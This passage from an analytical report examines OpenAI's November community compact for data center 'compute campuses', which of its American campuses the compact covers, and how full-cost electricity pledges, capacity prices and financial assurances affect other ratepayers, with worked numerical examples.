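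However, the compact is narrower in scope than the January plan, because it covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. The January plan named seven campuses: Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Saline Township in Michigan, and Port Washington and Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin. OpenAI was working with a partner on all of them, and few if any would qualify under the compact. The Ohio project, which is more than twice the size of the Georgia one, would not qualify either. Yet when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented the new policies to reporters, he used the Ohio project to illustrate the jobs a campus can bring, according to Seetharaman (2026) in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers*.

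The limit is understandable because OpenAI cannot sign the utility contract or post the deposit itself where a partner owns the site and buys the power. But as the tenant, it can ask for such terms in its lease, and in January it made promises about its partners' sites. The January plan presumably still applies to those sites, without the compact's added protections.

The wording of the electricity promise has also changed. In January OpenAI promised that its operations would not increase local prices, while the compact's central promise concerns what OpenAI pays. The two promises are fairly close in Georgia, but not in Ohio, where a data center that pays its whole bill can still raise the market price for its neighbors. The January promise, read literally, covered that increase, although OpenAI never explained how it would measure or prevent it. Of these pledges, only Anthropic's includes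 an explicit payment for such increases.

### Did the compact answer the election?

OpenAI gave two accounts of the timing. It said it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*), and Seetharaman dates the work to August. But on the day of publication, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers*).

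The August documents support much of the first account. The Texas letter covers electricity costs, water, noise and transparency, all main subjects of the compact. The Ohio announcement already includes the yearly report and a local agreement called a compact. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*, published the day before the election and based on Axios reporting, said OpenAI was planning community agreements and infrastructure commitments. A company would also struggle to draft and approve both the compact and the policy blueprint in two days.

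Two of the compact's most notable terms, financial assurances and an end to non-disclosure agreements, are harder to date because neither the Texas letter nor the Ohio announcement mentions them. No public draft shows whether OpenAI was working on them privately in August or added them in the autumn as the campaign against data centers grew.

The election hardly surprised OpenAI. Dozens of local measures had qualified for ballots by September, and Lehane, who had been following the campaign, reported that by early October one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers. Most of the critical ads ran in a few states, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. OpenAI probably wrote the compact in response to the opposition that produced the vote, and would probably have published something similar even if the results had been closer. The results made the compact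 more urgent and gave Lehane a reason to present an existing plan as a response to voters.

### Lehane's memo and the political campaign

Lehane's advertising figures come from a memo titled "2028: The AI Election", which Politico published the day before the midterms. According to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lehane argues in the memo that AI will be the main issue in the next presidential race. He asks candidates five questions, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. He wants a "third path" between people who would let AI advance without limits and those who would leave control of it to a small elite.

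Lehane imagines an early Democratic event at which the candidates have to raise their hands if they support a pause on data centers. Six months later, he writes, the United States could lose its lead in AI to China for lack of computing power. He suggests that supporting a pause might then become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. Many Democrats in Congress voted to authorize that war when it was popular, and the vote later hurt some of them, including Hillary Clinton in the 2008 primaries against Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start.

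The comparison is a useful warning that a popular position can later look wrong, but Lehane's timetable is hard to believe. Georgia Power will deliver electricity to OpenAI's campus in stages from 2028 to 2032, so stopping a project like that today would not reduce computing power for about two years. A long national pause could well reduce America's lead, especially if it also halted sites under construction. But Congress could not undo an invasion the way a legislature can lift a moratorium once the harm becomes clear.

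Lehane's polling does not show that a moratorium would be unpopular either, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. The figures he cites are about AI development as a whole, which 66 percent of respondents want to continue (including 53 percent who want stronger safeguards) and 24 percent want to pause. People can support AI development and still oppose a data center near their homes, as most voters did in the September Quinnipiac poll.

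The memo also says that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Even if this finding is correct, it has little bearing on whether the claims are true. Microsoft and Anthropic had acknowledged months earlier that data centers could push costs onto other customers, and OpenAI had promised to prevent it.

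The memo was part of a larger effort that included, according to Tom's Hardware, plans for a major public relations campaign to change how Americans see AI. Lehane called the midterms "a bit of a movie trailer" for 2028. OpenAI's leaders had spent much of the previous two years building ties with the Trump administration. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee, and Greg Brockman, the president, personally gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, according to Seetharaman. Those ties are less useful with Democrats in control of Congress and several governors' offices. Asked how OpenAI would win over skeptical Democrats, Lehane pointed to his work for Bill Clinton's administration and for Al Gore.

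Brockman explained the problem differently from Lehane. The day after the election, he said OpenAI had to do better at "communicating" why data centers can be beneficial, which implies that the opposition is largely a misunderstanding. OpenAI concedes more than that in the compact, because better communication would not require deposits, noise studies or an end to secrecy agreements.

### A new name for data centers

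The name change fits Brockman's explanation better. OpenAI argues that "compute campus" is apt because these sites support more economic activity than the term "data center" suggests. Lehane told reporters that the sites' hardware needs replacing every three to five years, which would keep skilled workers and suppliers busy after construction ends. By contrast, he described older data centers as "a black box in a pasture".

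The "campus" part of the name was already in use. OpenAI wrote of "Stargate campuses" and "AI campuses" in January, and Microsoft used "datacenter campus" for a site in Virginia. In July and August, OpenAI was still calling its Georgia and Ohio projects data centers. The main change by November was that OpenAI wanted everyone to drop the term "data center", which by then was appearing on ballots and in attack ads.

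Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem". He compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta while still running a social network. He also thought "campus" would lead people to expect something like a university, when the buildings mostly hold servers and power equipment. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected the term to confuse residents at first. He said that once they understood what a developer was building, they would object to the same ugly building, water use and higher energy costs as before.

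Both men's criticisms of the name are convincing, but they don't discredit the promises that came with it. Adamson said that rebranding works best after a company has improved its product, because people then have a reason to reconsider. OpenAI introduced the name before it had finished a campus under the compact. In Georgia, the most likely early example, the first power is not due until 2028.

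## What does the compact promise, and which campuses does it cover?

Deutscher reports that OpenAI makes one set of promises for all the campuses the compact covers and leaves each project's customized terms to local compacts. Few of the reported national promises contain a number, and OpenAI can't sensibly cap the water use of a site it has not chosen yet. If residents are to get limits, amounts and dates, OpenAI will have to put them in the local compacts.

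### The promises, clause by clause

OpenAI promises to involve residents while a project's plans can still change, according to EconoTimes. No one can check whether it keeps that promise without knowing which plans it means. In Georgia, OpenAI announced its campus on July 22 and scheduled a public open house for the next day. The design, phasing and financing could still change, and the company had already met local officials and community leaders. But it had also picked the site and was arranging 3.2 gigawatts of power. The open house came too late for residents to influence where the campus would go or roughly how large it would be. A local compact could specify when OpenAI must involve residents, such as before it buys land or signs a power contract.

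The promises of a local contact and annual progress reports are much easier to check, though accounts differ on when they start. EconoTimes reports that the contact will serve throughout the life of the campus. According to Deutscher, OpenAI will name the contact and start annual updates once construction is under way. On that schedule, residents would have no designated contact during planning, when their questions could still affect the project.

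OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of power for its campuses, and backs this with financial assurances that cover delays, reductions and cancellations. Covering delays is useful because a utility whose customer arrives two years late has to pay for equipment nobody is using. A deposit or letter of credit has a definite size, so outsiders can check it if OpenAI or the utility discloses the terms. "Full cost" is harder to check because people disagree about which costs a campus causes. The reported terms also don't define the "major" spending that has to wait for the assurances. OpenAI also promises to cut its campuses' power use when demand is particularly high, which becomes measurable once a contract states how many megawatts it will cut and how often.

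Each campus will have its own water plan, and OpenAI will publish how much water and electricity it uses, figures that can be checked against meters. OpenAI also says it prefers closed-loop or low-water cooling, but this is a weaker commitment because it could still choose another system where that was cheaper. It has made firmer promises for Georgia and Ohio, where it has said the data centers will use closed-loop cooling.

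OpenAI promises independent noise studies. EconoTimes reports that the company will publish them, along with construction plans, before operations begin and every year afterward, while Deutscher reports that construction plans and noise projections will come out before construction. Deutscher's timing makes more sense for the construction plans, which would be of little use after construction. Both accounts could be right about noise, because engineers can predict it from a design but can't measure it until the equipment is running. Neither account mentions a decibel limit, and without one OpenAI could keep this promise even if a study found that a campus was too loud.

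The reports also differ on non-disclosure agreements. Deutscher writes that OpenAI pledged not to use them. Sataua writes only that OpenAI will not require public officials to sign one as a condition of discussions or negotiations, so an official could still agree to sign. Both describe exceptions, which in the wording Deutscher quotes include "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". That could cover a lot, including the price a developer pays for power.

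OpenAI promises to publish the number of jobs it expects each campus to create, work with unions and training providers, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. Residents will be able to compare the forecast with the result, but a wrong forecast would not break OpenAI's promise. OpenAI could also work badly with unions without anyone being able to say it had failed. The same is true of its promise of sustained investment in priorities it chooses with residents, which has no reported amount or duration. In Georgia, by contrast, OpenAI has promised $80 million over the life of the project, which an auditor can check against payments.

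The compact's most measurable promises are therefore mostly to publish information. These are useful because residents in many of the towns that voted in November complained that they learned about projects too late. But a town that wants a campus to be quiet or use little water also needs limits on noise or water use.

### What "future" and "owns and operates" leave out

These promises cover only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, a limit readers could easily miss. Deutscher, for example, describes OpenAI paying for the electricity and grid upgrades "that its data centers require" without mentioning the limit.

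"Future" could mean at least three things: campuses that OpenAI had not announced, had not started building, or had not opened by November 5, 2026. Abilene is already running, so all three meanings exclude it. A campus announced in the summer but not yet under construction is excluded only by the first. It is also unclear whether a new building on an existing campus would count as a future campus.

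Ownership is more complicated, because a data center is rarely one piece of property. A developer often owns the land, the building and the electrical equipment, and rents them to a tenant who installs computers. Those computers may belong to the tenant, a cloud company or a lender. OpenAI could own every chip on a campus without owning the campus in the ordinary sense. A joint venture with an investor would be harder to classify, as would a sale and leaseback, in which a company sells something it built to recover its money and stays on as a tenant. If OpenAI did this after a campus opened, it would still operate the campus but no longer own it, and neighbors would want to know whether the annual reports and the local contact would continue.

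OpenAI must both own and run a campus for the compact to cover it. A campus that OpenAI owned but Oracle ran would not qualify, and neither would one that OpenAI ran in a rented building.

OpenAI's August letter to Texas used a broader phrase, "OpenAI-developed projects", which would include a campus that OpenAI designed and an investor owned. The November wording is closer to that of Microsoft's January pledge, but it covers much less for OpenAI. Microsoft owns many data centers, while OpenAI has mostly rented computing power from companies like Microsoft.

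OpenAI has a financial reason to lease more campuses. The owner of a campus has to fund it years before it earns anything, while under its Ohio lease OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. That suits a company that needs far more computing power than it can pay for today. OpenAI is unlikely to be leasing to avoid the compact, because commitments such as commissioning a noise study are minor compared with owning a multibillion-dollar campus. But a lease takes a campus out of the compact whatever the motive, and people living beside it have the same reasons to worry about their bills as those beside a campus OpenAI owns.

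### OpenAI's known American campuses

The table lists the seven campuses in OpenAI's January plan and the two large projects it announced over the summer. For the seven, the companies listed are mostly those OpenAI named in January, and a dash means it named no power supplier. The plan doesn't give the size of any of the seven campuses.

| Campus | Who develops, owns or runs it | Power supplier | Status | Which promises apply |
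|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle runs it | — | Operating | January plan |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle is the partner | — | In development in January 2026 | January plan |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy and OpenAI are developing it | SB Energy, for most of the power | In development in January 2026 | January plan; possibly the Texas letter |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle is the partner | — | In development in January 2026 | January plan |
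| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital is developing it for Oracle and OpenAI | DTE Energy | Under construction | January plan |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage is building it for Oracle and OpenAI | WEC Energy Group | Under construction | January plan |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | — | In development in January 2026 | January plan; Microsoft's pledge |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI is designing and developing it; no owner named | Georgia Power | 3.2 gigawatts planned for 2028 to 2032 | July promises; possibly the compact |
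| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy will build, own and operate it | Existing AEP infrastructure at first, then new power plants | About 8 gigawatts of computing planned by 2032 | August promises |

None of the nine campuses is certain to qualify for the compact. Abilene, Mount Pleasant and Pike County clearly do not, because another company owns or runs each of them. Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Saline Township and Port Washington almost certainly do not either, because Oracle is OpenAI's partner at all four and all four were under way long before November. Milam County is slightly less clear, because OpenAI says it is developing the campus with SB Energy and does not say in the January plan who will own it. But the site was in development ten months before the compact, so it is unlikely to count as a "future" campus.

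### Project Camellia

The remaining campus is Project Camellia, in Effingham County near Savannah. It will cover 1,400 acres, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2GW data center*. Spending $30 billion on 3.2 gigawatts works out to about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That is probably too little to include most of the chips, which usually cost several times as much as the buildings.

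OpenAI's contract allows Georgia Power to cut deliveries by up to 1,000 of the planned 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, EconoTimes reports. The site is in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, on land already zoned for industry, where an earlier plan called for warehouses. OpenAI argues that its campus will bring less traffic and use less water than the warehouses would have. The existing zoning also helps OpenAI because it leaves opponents no rezoning to challenge at the ballot, as there was in Wilmington, Ohio.

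Whether the compact covers Project Camellia depends on decisions that OpenAI had not announced in July. OpenAI listed financing and the "operating model" among the matters still to be worked out, and it expected to involve "infrastructure and financing partners". It also said that the project would be entirely privately funded, but that could include money from partners. The compact should apply if OpenAI keeps the campus and runs it, unless "future" is read in the narrowest sense. Read literally, the compact would not apply if an investor bought the buildings and rented them to OpenAI.

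OpenAI has presented the project as an example of its new approach. Three days before the compact, it used Georgia as the model when it launched its Grid Protectors Program, a plan for "our future campuses" to reduce demand when the grid is under strain. The compact's announcement also mentions the Georgia Power agreement and a grant for school meals in the county. But being mentioned there does not show that a site qualifies, because the announcement also mentions a childcare commitment in Pike County, where SB Energy will own and operate the campus.

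Whether the national compact covers the Effingham County campus matters less than it would elsewhere, because OpenAI's July promises on electricity costs and an independent audit apply either way. OpenAI also plans a Georgia Community Compact with "clear accountability measures". The audit will be yearly and public, which is more than the reported national terms offer. Those terms call for independent noise studies but otherwise rely on OpenAI's own progress reports. If the campus falls outside the national compact, residents would mainly lose the promise of financial assurances and the limits on secrecy, unless OpenAI writes both into the Georgia agreement.

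### The Pike County project

The Ohio campus is much larger. SB Energy will own it, and OpenAI will be the tenant. The site is a mix of private land and cleaned-up federal land. Nvidia, whose chips will be the only AI hardware there, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the planned total, in 2028, largely using infrastructure that the utility AEP already has. The rest needs new transmission lines and new power plants, some of them burning natural gas. OpenAI says that development also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. With so much still to arrange, the project could easily end up smaller or later than planned.

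The compact's financial assurances are meant for this situation, and Pike County has no published equivalent. SB Energy is to pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines, but the August announcement does not explain who would pay if it stopped halfway. Nvidia is providing credit support for the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Such support normally reassures lenders and suppliers that somebody will pay them. It may make the project less likely to fail, but it is not a deposit that AEP could draw on to protect its other customers.

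OpenAI could close much of this gap through the planned Ohio Community Compact. As the tenant for 8 gigawatts, it has plenty of bargaining power to get SB Energy to accept the national terms on deposits, noise and secrecy.

### The share of planned capacity

Project Camellia, in Georgia, is only one of nine campuses, but it is large, so its share of gigawatts is a better measure than its share of campuses. OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States by April. The 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia and 8 in Ohio, both announced later, bring the total to at least 21.2. If the compact covers the Georgia campus, it covers about 15 percent of that total.

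The estimate is rough. If OpenAI had already counted Georgia in April, the total falls to about 18 gigawatts and the share rises to 18 percent. But the Ohio figure counts only the computing equipment, while the Georgia figure covers all the power the utility will deliver. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth to Ohio's demand, the share drops to 14 percent. It would be even lower if the April total was well above 10 gigawatts.

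Who ends up owning the Georgia campus matters more than any of these corrections. The compact covers roughly one-seventh of OpenAI's known American plans if OpenAI owns the campus, but none of them if a partner does. In that case, the promises would apply only to a campus that OpenAI has not yet announced.

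## What does it mean to pay the full cost of electricity?

In the wording Slashdot reprinted, OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of the electricity its campuses use and of "the infrastructure needed to serve us". Serving a campus involves six kinds of cost, and the promise covers some more clearly than others.

| Cost | What the money pays for | Does OpenAI's wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and other running costs of power plants | Yes |
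| Capacity | Keeping enough plants available for peak hours | Yes for the campus's own share, but not for any increase in what others pay |
| Direct connection | The line and substation that serve only the campus | Yes |
| Wider network upgrades | Stronger lines and substations that many customers share | Yes in principle, but the share is open to dispute |
| New power plants | Plants the region would not otherwise need | Probably where a utility builds them, unclear elsewhere |
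| Early exit | Equipment that is still unpaid when a campus shrinks or closes | Partly, through financial assurances of unstated size |

### Energy, wires and power plants

Energy is the easiest cost to calculate. A campus that can draw 1,000 megawatts and averages 90 percent of that uses about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.9). At $60 per megawatt-hour, it pays about $473 million. Every large customer already pays for its energy, so this part of OpenAI's promise changes little.

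Energy can also make up most of the total cost. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) compares the cheapest way to run and expand a model grid with and without a data center that draws a constant 500 megawatts. The data center adds $1.79 billion over the planning period, and 84 percent of that is operating costs, mainly for the extra fuel that power plants burn. The remaining $283 million is for additional construction. Most arguments about who pays for a data center campus concern construction, because utilities recover that cost over decades and from many customers.

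In *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about a deal between the utility AES Indiana and Google, Paullin (2026) notes that local grid projects are easier to trace to one data center than regional upgrades, which can benefit customers in several states. Suppose a campus needs a new high-voltage line in 2029, and a nearby city would have needed the same line in 2036. OpenAI could keep its promise either by paying for the whole line, in which case the city would get it free, or by paying for having the line seven years early and sharing the cost after that.

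The rule for dividing transmission costs among customers can change household bills even when the total cost stays the same. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) simulates a case in which data centers pay about $0.82 billion of a $2.72 billion annual transmission bill. If the rule leaves their demand out of the peak-demand figures that determine each customer's share, the household transmission charge rises from 0.52 to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $2.30 more each month. Something similar can happen in practice where shares depend on demand in a few peak hours, because a data center that cuts its consumption in those hours avoids much of the charge even though it uses the lines for the rest of the year.

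The largest gap in the compact's wording concerns new power plants. OpenAI's January plan and the White House pledge both mention new generation, but the compact's reported promise mentions only infrastructure. A power plant is infrastructure in the ordinary sense, so the promise should cover one that a regulated utility builds for a data center campus, as in Georgia.

In Ohio's market, a campus is billed for a new power plant only if it has signed a contract to buy the plant's output. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for the Pike County project's grid upgrades and transmission lines, but does not say who will pay for the new power plants. The voluntary White House pledge still applies to those plants.

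### Average cost and incremental cost

Even when everyone agrees on which equipment a campus uses, there are two ways to calculate what it owes. Average cost divides the cost of the whole system among all its users. Incremental cost is what the system costs with the campus minus what it would have cost without it.

Utilities mostly charge average cost. As *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains, traditional regulation does not systematically separate new equipment from old within a class of customers. It pools their costs and divides the total. This works well enough when demand grows slowly and customers are similar, but badly when a single customer needs a lot of expensive new equipment.

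*Will the New OpenAI Data Center Raise Georgia Power Bills?*, an article by Shober for the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, estimates how OpenAI's Georgia campus would affect what homes pay for power plants. It uses figures from Georgia Power's last rate case, in which peak demand was about 16,000 megawatts and homes paid roughly half the cost of the utility's plants. Adding OpenAI's 3,200 megawatts would cut their share to about 42 percent. But new plants now cost twice as much as older ones, according to Shober, so homes would pay a smaller share of a larger total.

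To see which effect is larger, suppose the existing plants cost customers $1.6 billion a year, or $100,000 per megawatt of peak demand. The figure is invented, but the proportions don't depend on it. If new plants cost twice as much per megawatt, the 3,200 megawatts for OpenAI add $640 million, for a total of $2.24 billion. Spread over 19,200 megawatts, that is about $117,000 per megawatt.

| Yearly cost of power plants | Before the campus | Campus pays average cost | Campus pays incremental cost |
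|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | — | $373 million | $640 million |
| Homes | $800 million | $933 million | $800 million |
| Other businesses | $800 million | $933 million | $800 million |
| Total | $1.6 billion | $2.24 billion | $2.24 billion |

If the campus pays average cost, it pays the same per megawatt as any other customer, but homes and other businesses each pay $133 million more than before. OpenAI could still reasonably call that its full share. If the campus pays incremental cost, other customers' bills stay the same. If new plants cost the same as old ones, the campus would pay $320 million under either method. If new plants were cheaper, a campus paying average cost would pay more than the cost it added, and everyone else would save.

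This example shows why Georgia needs its rule against passing a campus's costs to existing customers, though the example doesn't mean Georgia Power will charge OpenAI average cost.

Incremental cost seems the fairer method, but it is hard to apply because the utility must predict what it would build without the data center. In the 500-megawatt model, the cheapest plan with the data center includes a new $368 million gas plant. The cheapest plan without it includes an $85 million transmission line that the gas plant makes unnecessary, so the data center adds only $283 million to construction costs. A utility and its customer could argue for months over whether the customer should pay $283 million or $368 million, especially since a real utility has thousands of lines to consider.

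The incremental cost of serving a customer also depends on the order in which customers arrive. Imagine a utility with 1,000 megawatts to spare and two new campuses that each need 1,000 megawatts. The first to sign uses the spare capacity and adds almost nothing to construction costs, while the second requires a new power plant. Charging each its incremental cost would give them very different bills for the same service because one signed a few weeks earlier. Existing customers also add to demand when they buy electric cars or replace gas furnaces with heat pumps, and utilities do not charge them separately for the next power plant.

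These objections are good reasons to group campuses that arrive at about the same time, but weaker reasons to pool a campus with homes. A household's new heat pump adds a few kilowatts, while Project Camellia alone would add a fifth to the peak demand in Georgia Power's last rate study. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* describes a compromise in which the utility puts very large customers in their own rate class, assigns that class the clearly incremental costs, and spreads the rest across all customers.

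OpenAI's statements favor the incremental reading. In its January plan, OpenAI mentioned funding "the incremental generation and grid upgrades our load requires". In July, it promised that Georgia residents' rates would not rise because of the project, a promise that would be broken in the average-cost example above. The phrase "needed to serve us" also suggests costs that would not exist without the campus. But a utility that charged OpenAI an ordinary average rate could still say that the company had paid in full, so a local compact should specify which method it uses.

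### The capacity price that everyone pays

In a capacity market, a campus can also raise the price that everyone else pays. Consider a region that buys 150,000 megawatts of capacity, roughly the size of PJM. If a new 1,000-megawatt campus lifts the auction price by $10 per megawatt-day, all customers together pay

150,000 megawatts × $10 × 365 days = about $548 million more a year.

The campus buys 1,000 of those megawatts, so it pays $3.65 million of the increase. Other customers pay the remaining $544 million, which is more than the campus's entire energy bill of $473 million. A home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay only about $11 more a year. If ten campuses each had the same effect, its increase would be $110 a year, and households would probably notice.

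The $10 is an assumption, and the real figure could be far higher or lower. Another campus may barely move the price in a region with plenty of idle plants, but when supply is tight, even a small increase in demand can raise it a lot, up to the limit set by the market's rules. PJM's price reached its limit of $333 per megawatt-day in consecutive auctions, according to the blog post *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* At that price, a 1,000-megawatt campus would pay about $122 million a year for its own capacity. One more campus could not push the price above the limit, but it would leave the region with less protection against blackouts. The post reports that PJM had already fallen 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target.

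Some households are also partly protected. If their utility owns power plants and sells the capacity in the same auction, a higher price raises its income as well as its costs, and regulators can pass that income back to customers. Households whose supplier buys everything from the market don't have this offset.

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI should not have to pay for this effect. The higher price moves money from customers to the owners of power plants, and most of that money does not pay for extra fuel or steel. Every buyer has some effect on the market price. A family that moves to a town makes houses there slightly more expensive, and nobody expects it to compensate the other buyers. High capacity prices also encourage companies to build plants, which should eventually bring the price down.

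But households can't easily wait for that, and in the meantime the owners of old plants collect the higher price without doing anything to earn it. People also have less choice about using electricity than about buying a house, and few newcomers to a housing market are large enough to move prices across thirteen states.

If OpenAI accepted this responsibility, it could pay for new capacity that opens when the campus does, or compensate other customers, as Anthropic has promised to do.

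Data centers' effect on wholesale electricity prices may matter more than how grid costs are shared. The simulation in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* supports this. Changing the rule for sharing transmission costs raised the total increase in household costs from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kilowatt-hour but did not change the part that came from wholesale prices, so even a perfect cost-sharing rule would leave that part in place.

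### If the campus closes early

All these calculations depend on the campus staying open. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion on equipment to serve the campus and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, or $40 million a year. If the campus closes after six years, it has paid $240 million, and $960 million remains. If the customer has provided a $300 million guarantee, the utility collects that and still has $660 million to recover. Other customers pay the remainder unless shareholders absorb the loss or a new customer takes over the equipment.

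They would pay more than $660 million in total because the utility also earns a return. At the 7.5 percent return used earlier, the first year's charge would be $77 million, with $27.5 million going toward the balance and $49.5 million to the utility's return.

The utility might do much better than this. Where demand is growing, another data center may want the same substation, and a power plant can sell its output to someone else. But if the first campus closes because demand for AI has fallen, other AI companies will probably be cutting back too, so the equipment would be hardest to reuse when closures are most likely.

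Financial assurances are meant to cover such losses. Before ordering equipment, the utility estimates how much it would lose if the customer left, and the customer provides security for some or all of that amount. If the customer later fails to pay, the utility uses the security to cover what it is owed. OpenAI's promise to provide its assurances before major spending begins makes sense, because a utility that has already ordered turbines has little power to insist on security.

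The utility's protection also depends on the type of security. A cash deposit is the safest for the utility, but it ties up money the customer could spend on chips. A letter of credit lets the utility collect from a bank, but it often runs for a year at a time, so the contract has to allow the utility to collect if the bank declines to renew. A corporate guarantee is a promise by another company, usually the customer's owner, and is only as good as that company's ability to pay. If OpenAI set up a subsidiary to own a campus and guaranteed its debts, the guarantee would protect the utility if the subsidiary failed but not if OpenAI did.

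The size of the guarantee also matters. In the example, the utility's possible loss is $1.2 billion on the day the campus opens and falls by $40 million a year. A fixed guarantee of $300 million would not cover the whole loss until 22.5 years after opening. If a bank charged 2 percent a year, a letter of credit for the full $1.2 billion would cost $24 million annually, about 5 percent of what the campus spends on energy. That seems affordable, but the bank might also demand collateral from a company that still relies on investors' money. OpenAI has not published an amount or a formula, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee would cover a quarter of a utility's loss or all of it.

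If a contract is too short, a customer can fulfill it and still leave part of the cost unpaid. Shober writes that Georgia Power's contracts with large customers typically last around 15 years. In that time, the campus in the example would pay half of the $1.2 billion and could then leave. The utility would have to recover the remaining $600 million from someone else. It could avoid this by charging the campus $80 million a year instead of $40 million, which would recover the whole cost during the contract.

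OpenAI's assurances protect other customers if a project is "delayed, reduced, or canceled". That wording covers a campus that never opens or never reaches its planned size, but it less clearly covers one that opens on time, runs at full power for six years and then closes. OpenAI may intend to include that case, but a local compact or utility contract would have to make that clear.

Georgia Power has accepted some of this risk. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that the utility promised not to collect any shortfall from other ratepayers if OpenAI or another data center ends its contract early. The loss would presumably fall on the utility's shareholders, so customers' protection would not depend on the size of OpenAI's guarantee. But Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the agreement was "full of 'ifs'" that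 could allow incremental costs to reach other customers in later proceedings.

### How a large customer can lower other people's bills

Data center companies and many utilities argue that a campus can leave other customers better off by paying part of the grid's fixed costs, which stay the same however much power people use.

A hypothetical utility with a peak of 5,000 megawatts sells 20 terawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $1 billion, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new 1,000-megawatt data center campus pays for all its energy and contributes another 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to fixed costs, or $158 million a year. If the utility can serve the campus with existing equipment, the fixed costs left for other customers fall to $842 million, and a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $8 a month.

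Now suppose the utility has to build plants and lines that cost $200 million a year. The campus still contributes $158 million, but the other customers have to pay the remaining $42 million on top of what they paid before. The same home pays about $2 more a month. A campus paying the same rate can therefore raise other customers' bills in one place and lower them in another.

For EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, the central question is how much it costs over the long run to serve the new demand. Other customers' bills do not change if the campus pays exactly this incremental cost, and they fall if it pays more. A company that promises only to pay its full cost, defined this way, is therefore promising to leave other customers no worse off, but not to lower their bills.

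The steady demand of data centers is an advantage because it lets a utility spread the cost of a power plant over far more sales. E3 (2026), an energy consultancy, puts data centers' average use at 80 to 90 percent of their peak, compared with 30 to 40 percent for homes. Its summary carries the name of CloudHQ, a data center company. Each megawatt of peak demand brings in 7,884 megawatt-hours of sales a year at 90 percent average use, but 3,066 at 35 percent.

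Still, steady use does not remove the need for the plant. A data center that runs at 90 percent is almost certainly running at the hour when everyone else needs power too, so E3 makes its argument conditional on available capacity. In a longer paper on the Virginia utility Dominion, E3 (2026) says data centers can ease rates "under the right system conditions and rate structures".

Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves much of Northern California, has said that each additional 1,000 megawatts of data center demand could cut its customers' monthly bills by roughly 1 to 2 percent, according to a memo from CloudHQ. On a $200 bill, that is $2 to $4. This is plausible for a utility with high fixed costs and room on its grid, but the forecast comes from a company that earns more when it builds more, and it may not hold in a region that is already short of power plants.

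Spare capacity also runs out. A thousand megawatts is a fifth of the peak in the example, and few utilities have that much idle equipment beyond the reserve they need for emergencies. The first campus in a region may lower bills by using existing spare capacity, while the third or fourth requires new plants at today's prices. An early study of a data center's effect on bills could therefore be correct but a poor guide to the effect of later ones.

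The gain also has to reach customers. When a utility's sales grow between rate cases, the extra income does not automatically lower rates. Kann and Swartz report that Georgia Power's base rates are frozen and that the new rates it will propose in 2028 would take effect in 2029. The utility has pledged that those rates will put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average residential bill, up from an earlier pledge of $8.50.

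That pledge means that base rates will be $15 lower than they would otherwise have been, not $15 lower than they are now. A bill that would have risen by $25 could still rise by $10. The comparison also depends on what "otherwise" includes. If Georgia Power compares its new rates with those it would charge after building the same plants without any data centers to pay for them, almost any payment from data centers will look like a saving. A fair comparison would leave out both the data centers and the plants built for them.

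Customers in Georgia have had trouble checking such a promise before. In an earlier planning case, Georgia Power agreed that large new customers would put downward pressure of at least $2.89 a month on typical residential bills from 2026 to 2028. According to testimony that Shober cites, the utility has never produced verifiable evidence of this effect.

Companies that can't get grid power quickly enough may build their own power plants. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas with its own gas plants and no grid connection. Such a campus doesn't use the utility's lines or leave the utility with unpaid equipment costs, but it also contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs. Pomerantz, a critic of utilities, would rather have governments offer data centers faster connections in return for payments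 that benefit all ratepayers. A company might agree to pay more than the incremental cost of serving it, because a campus full of expensive chips loses a great deal of money until it has power.

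## Have data centers raised other people's electricity bills?

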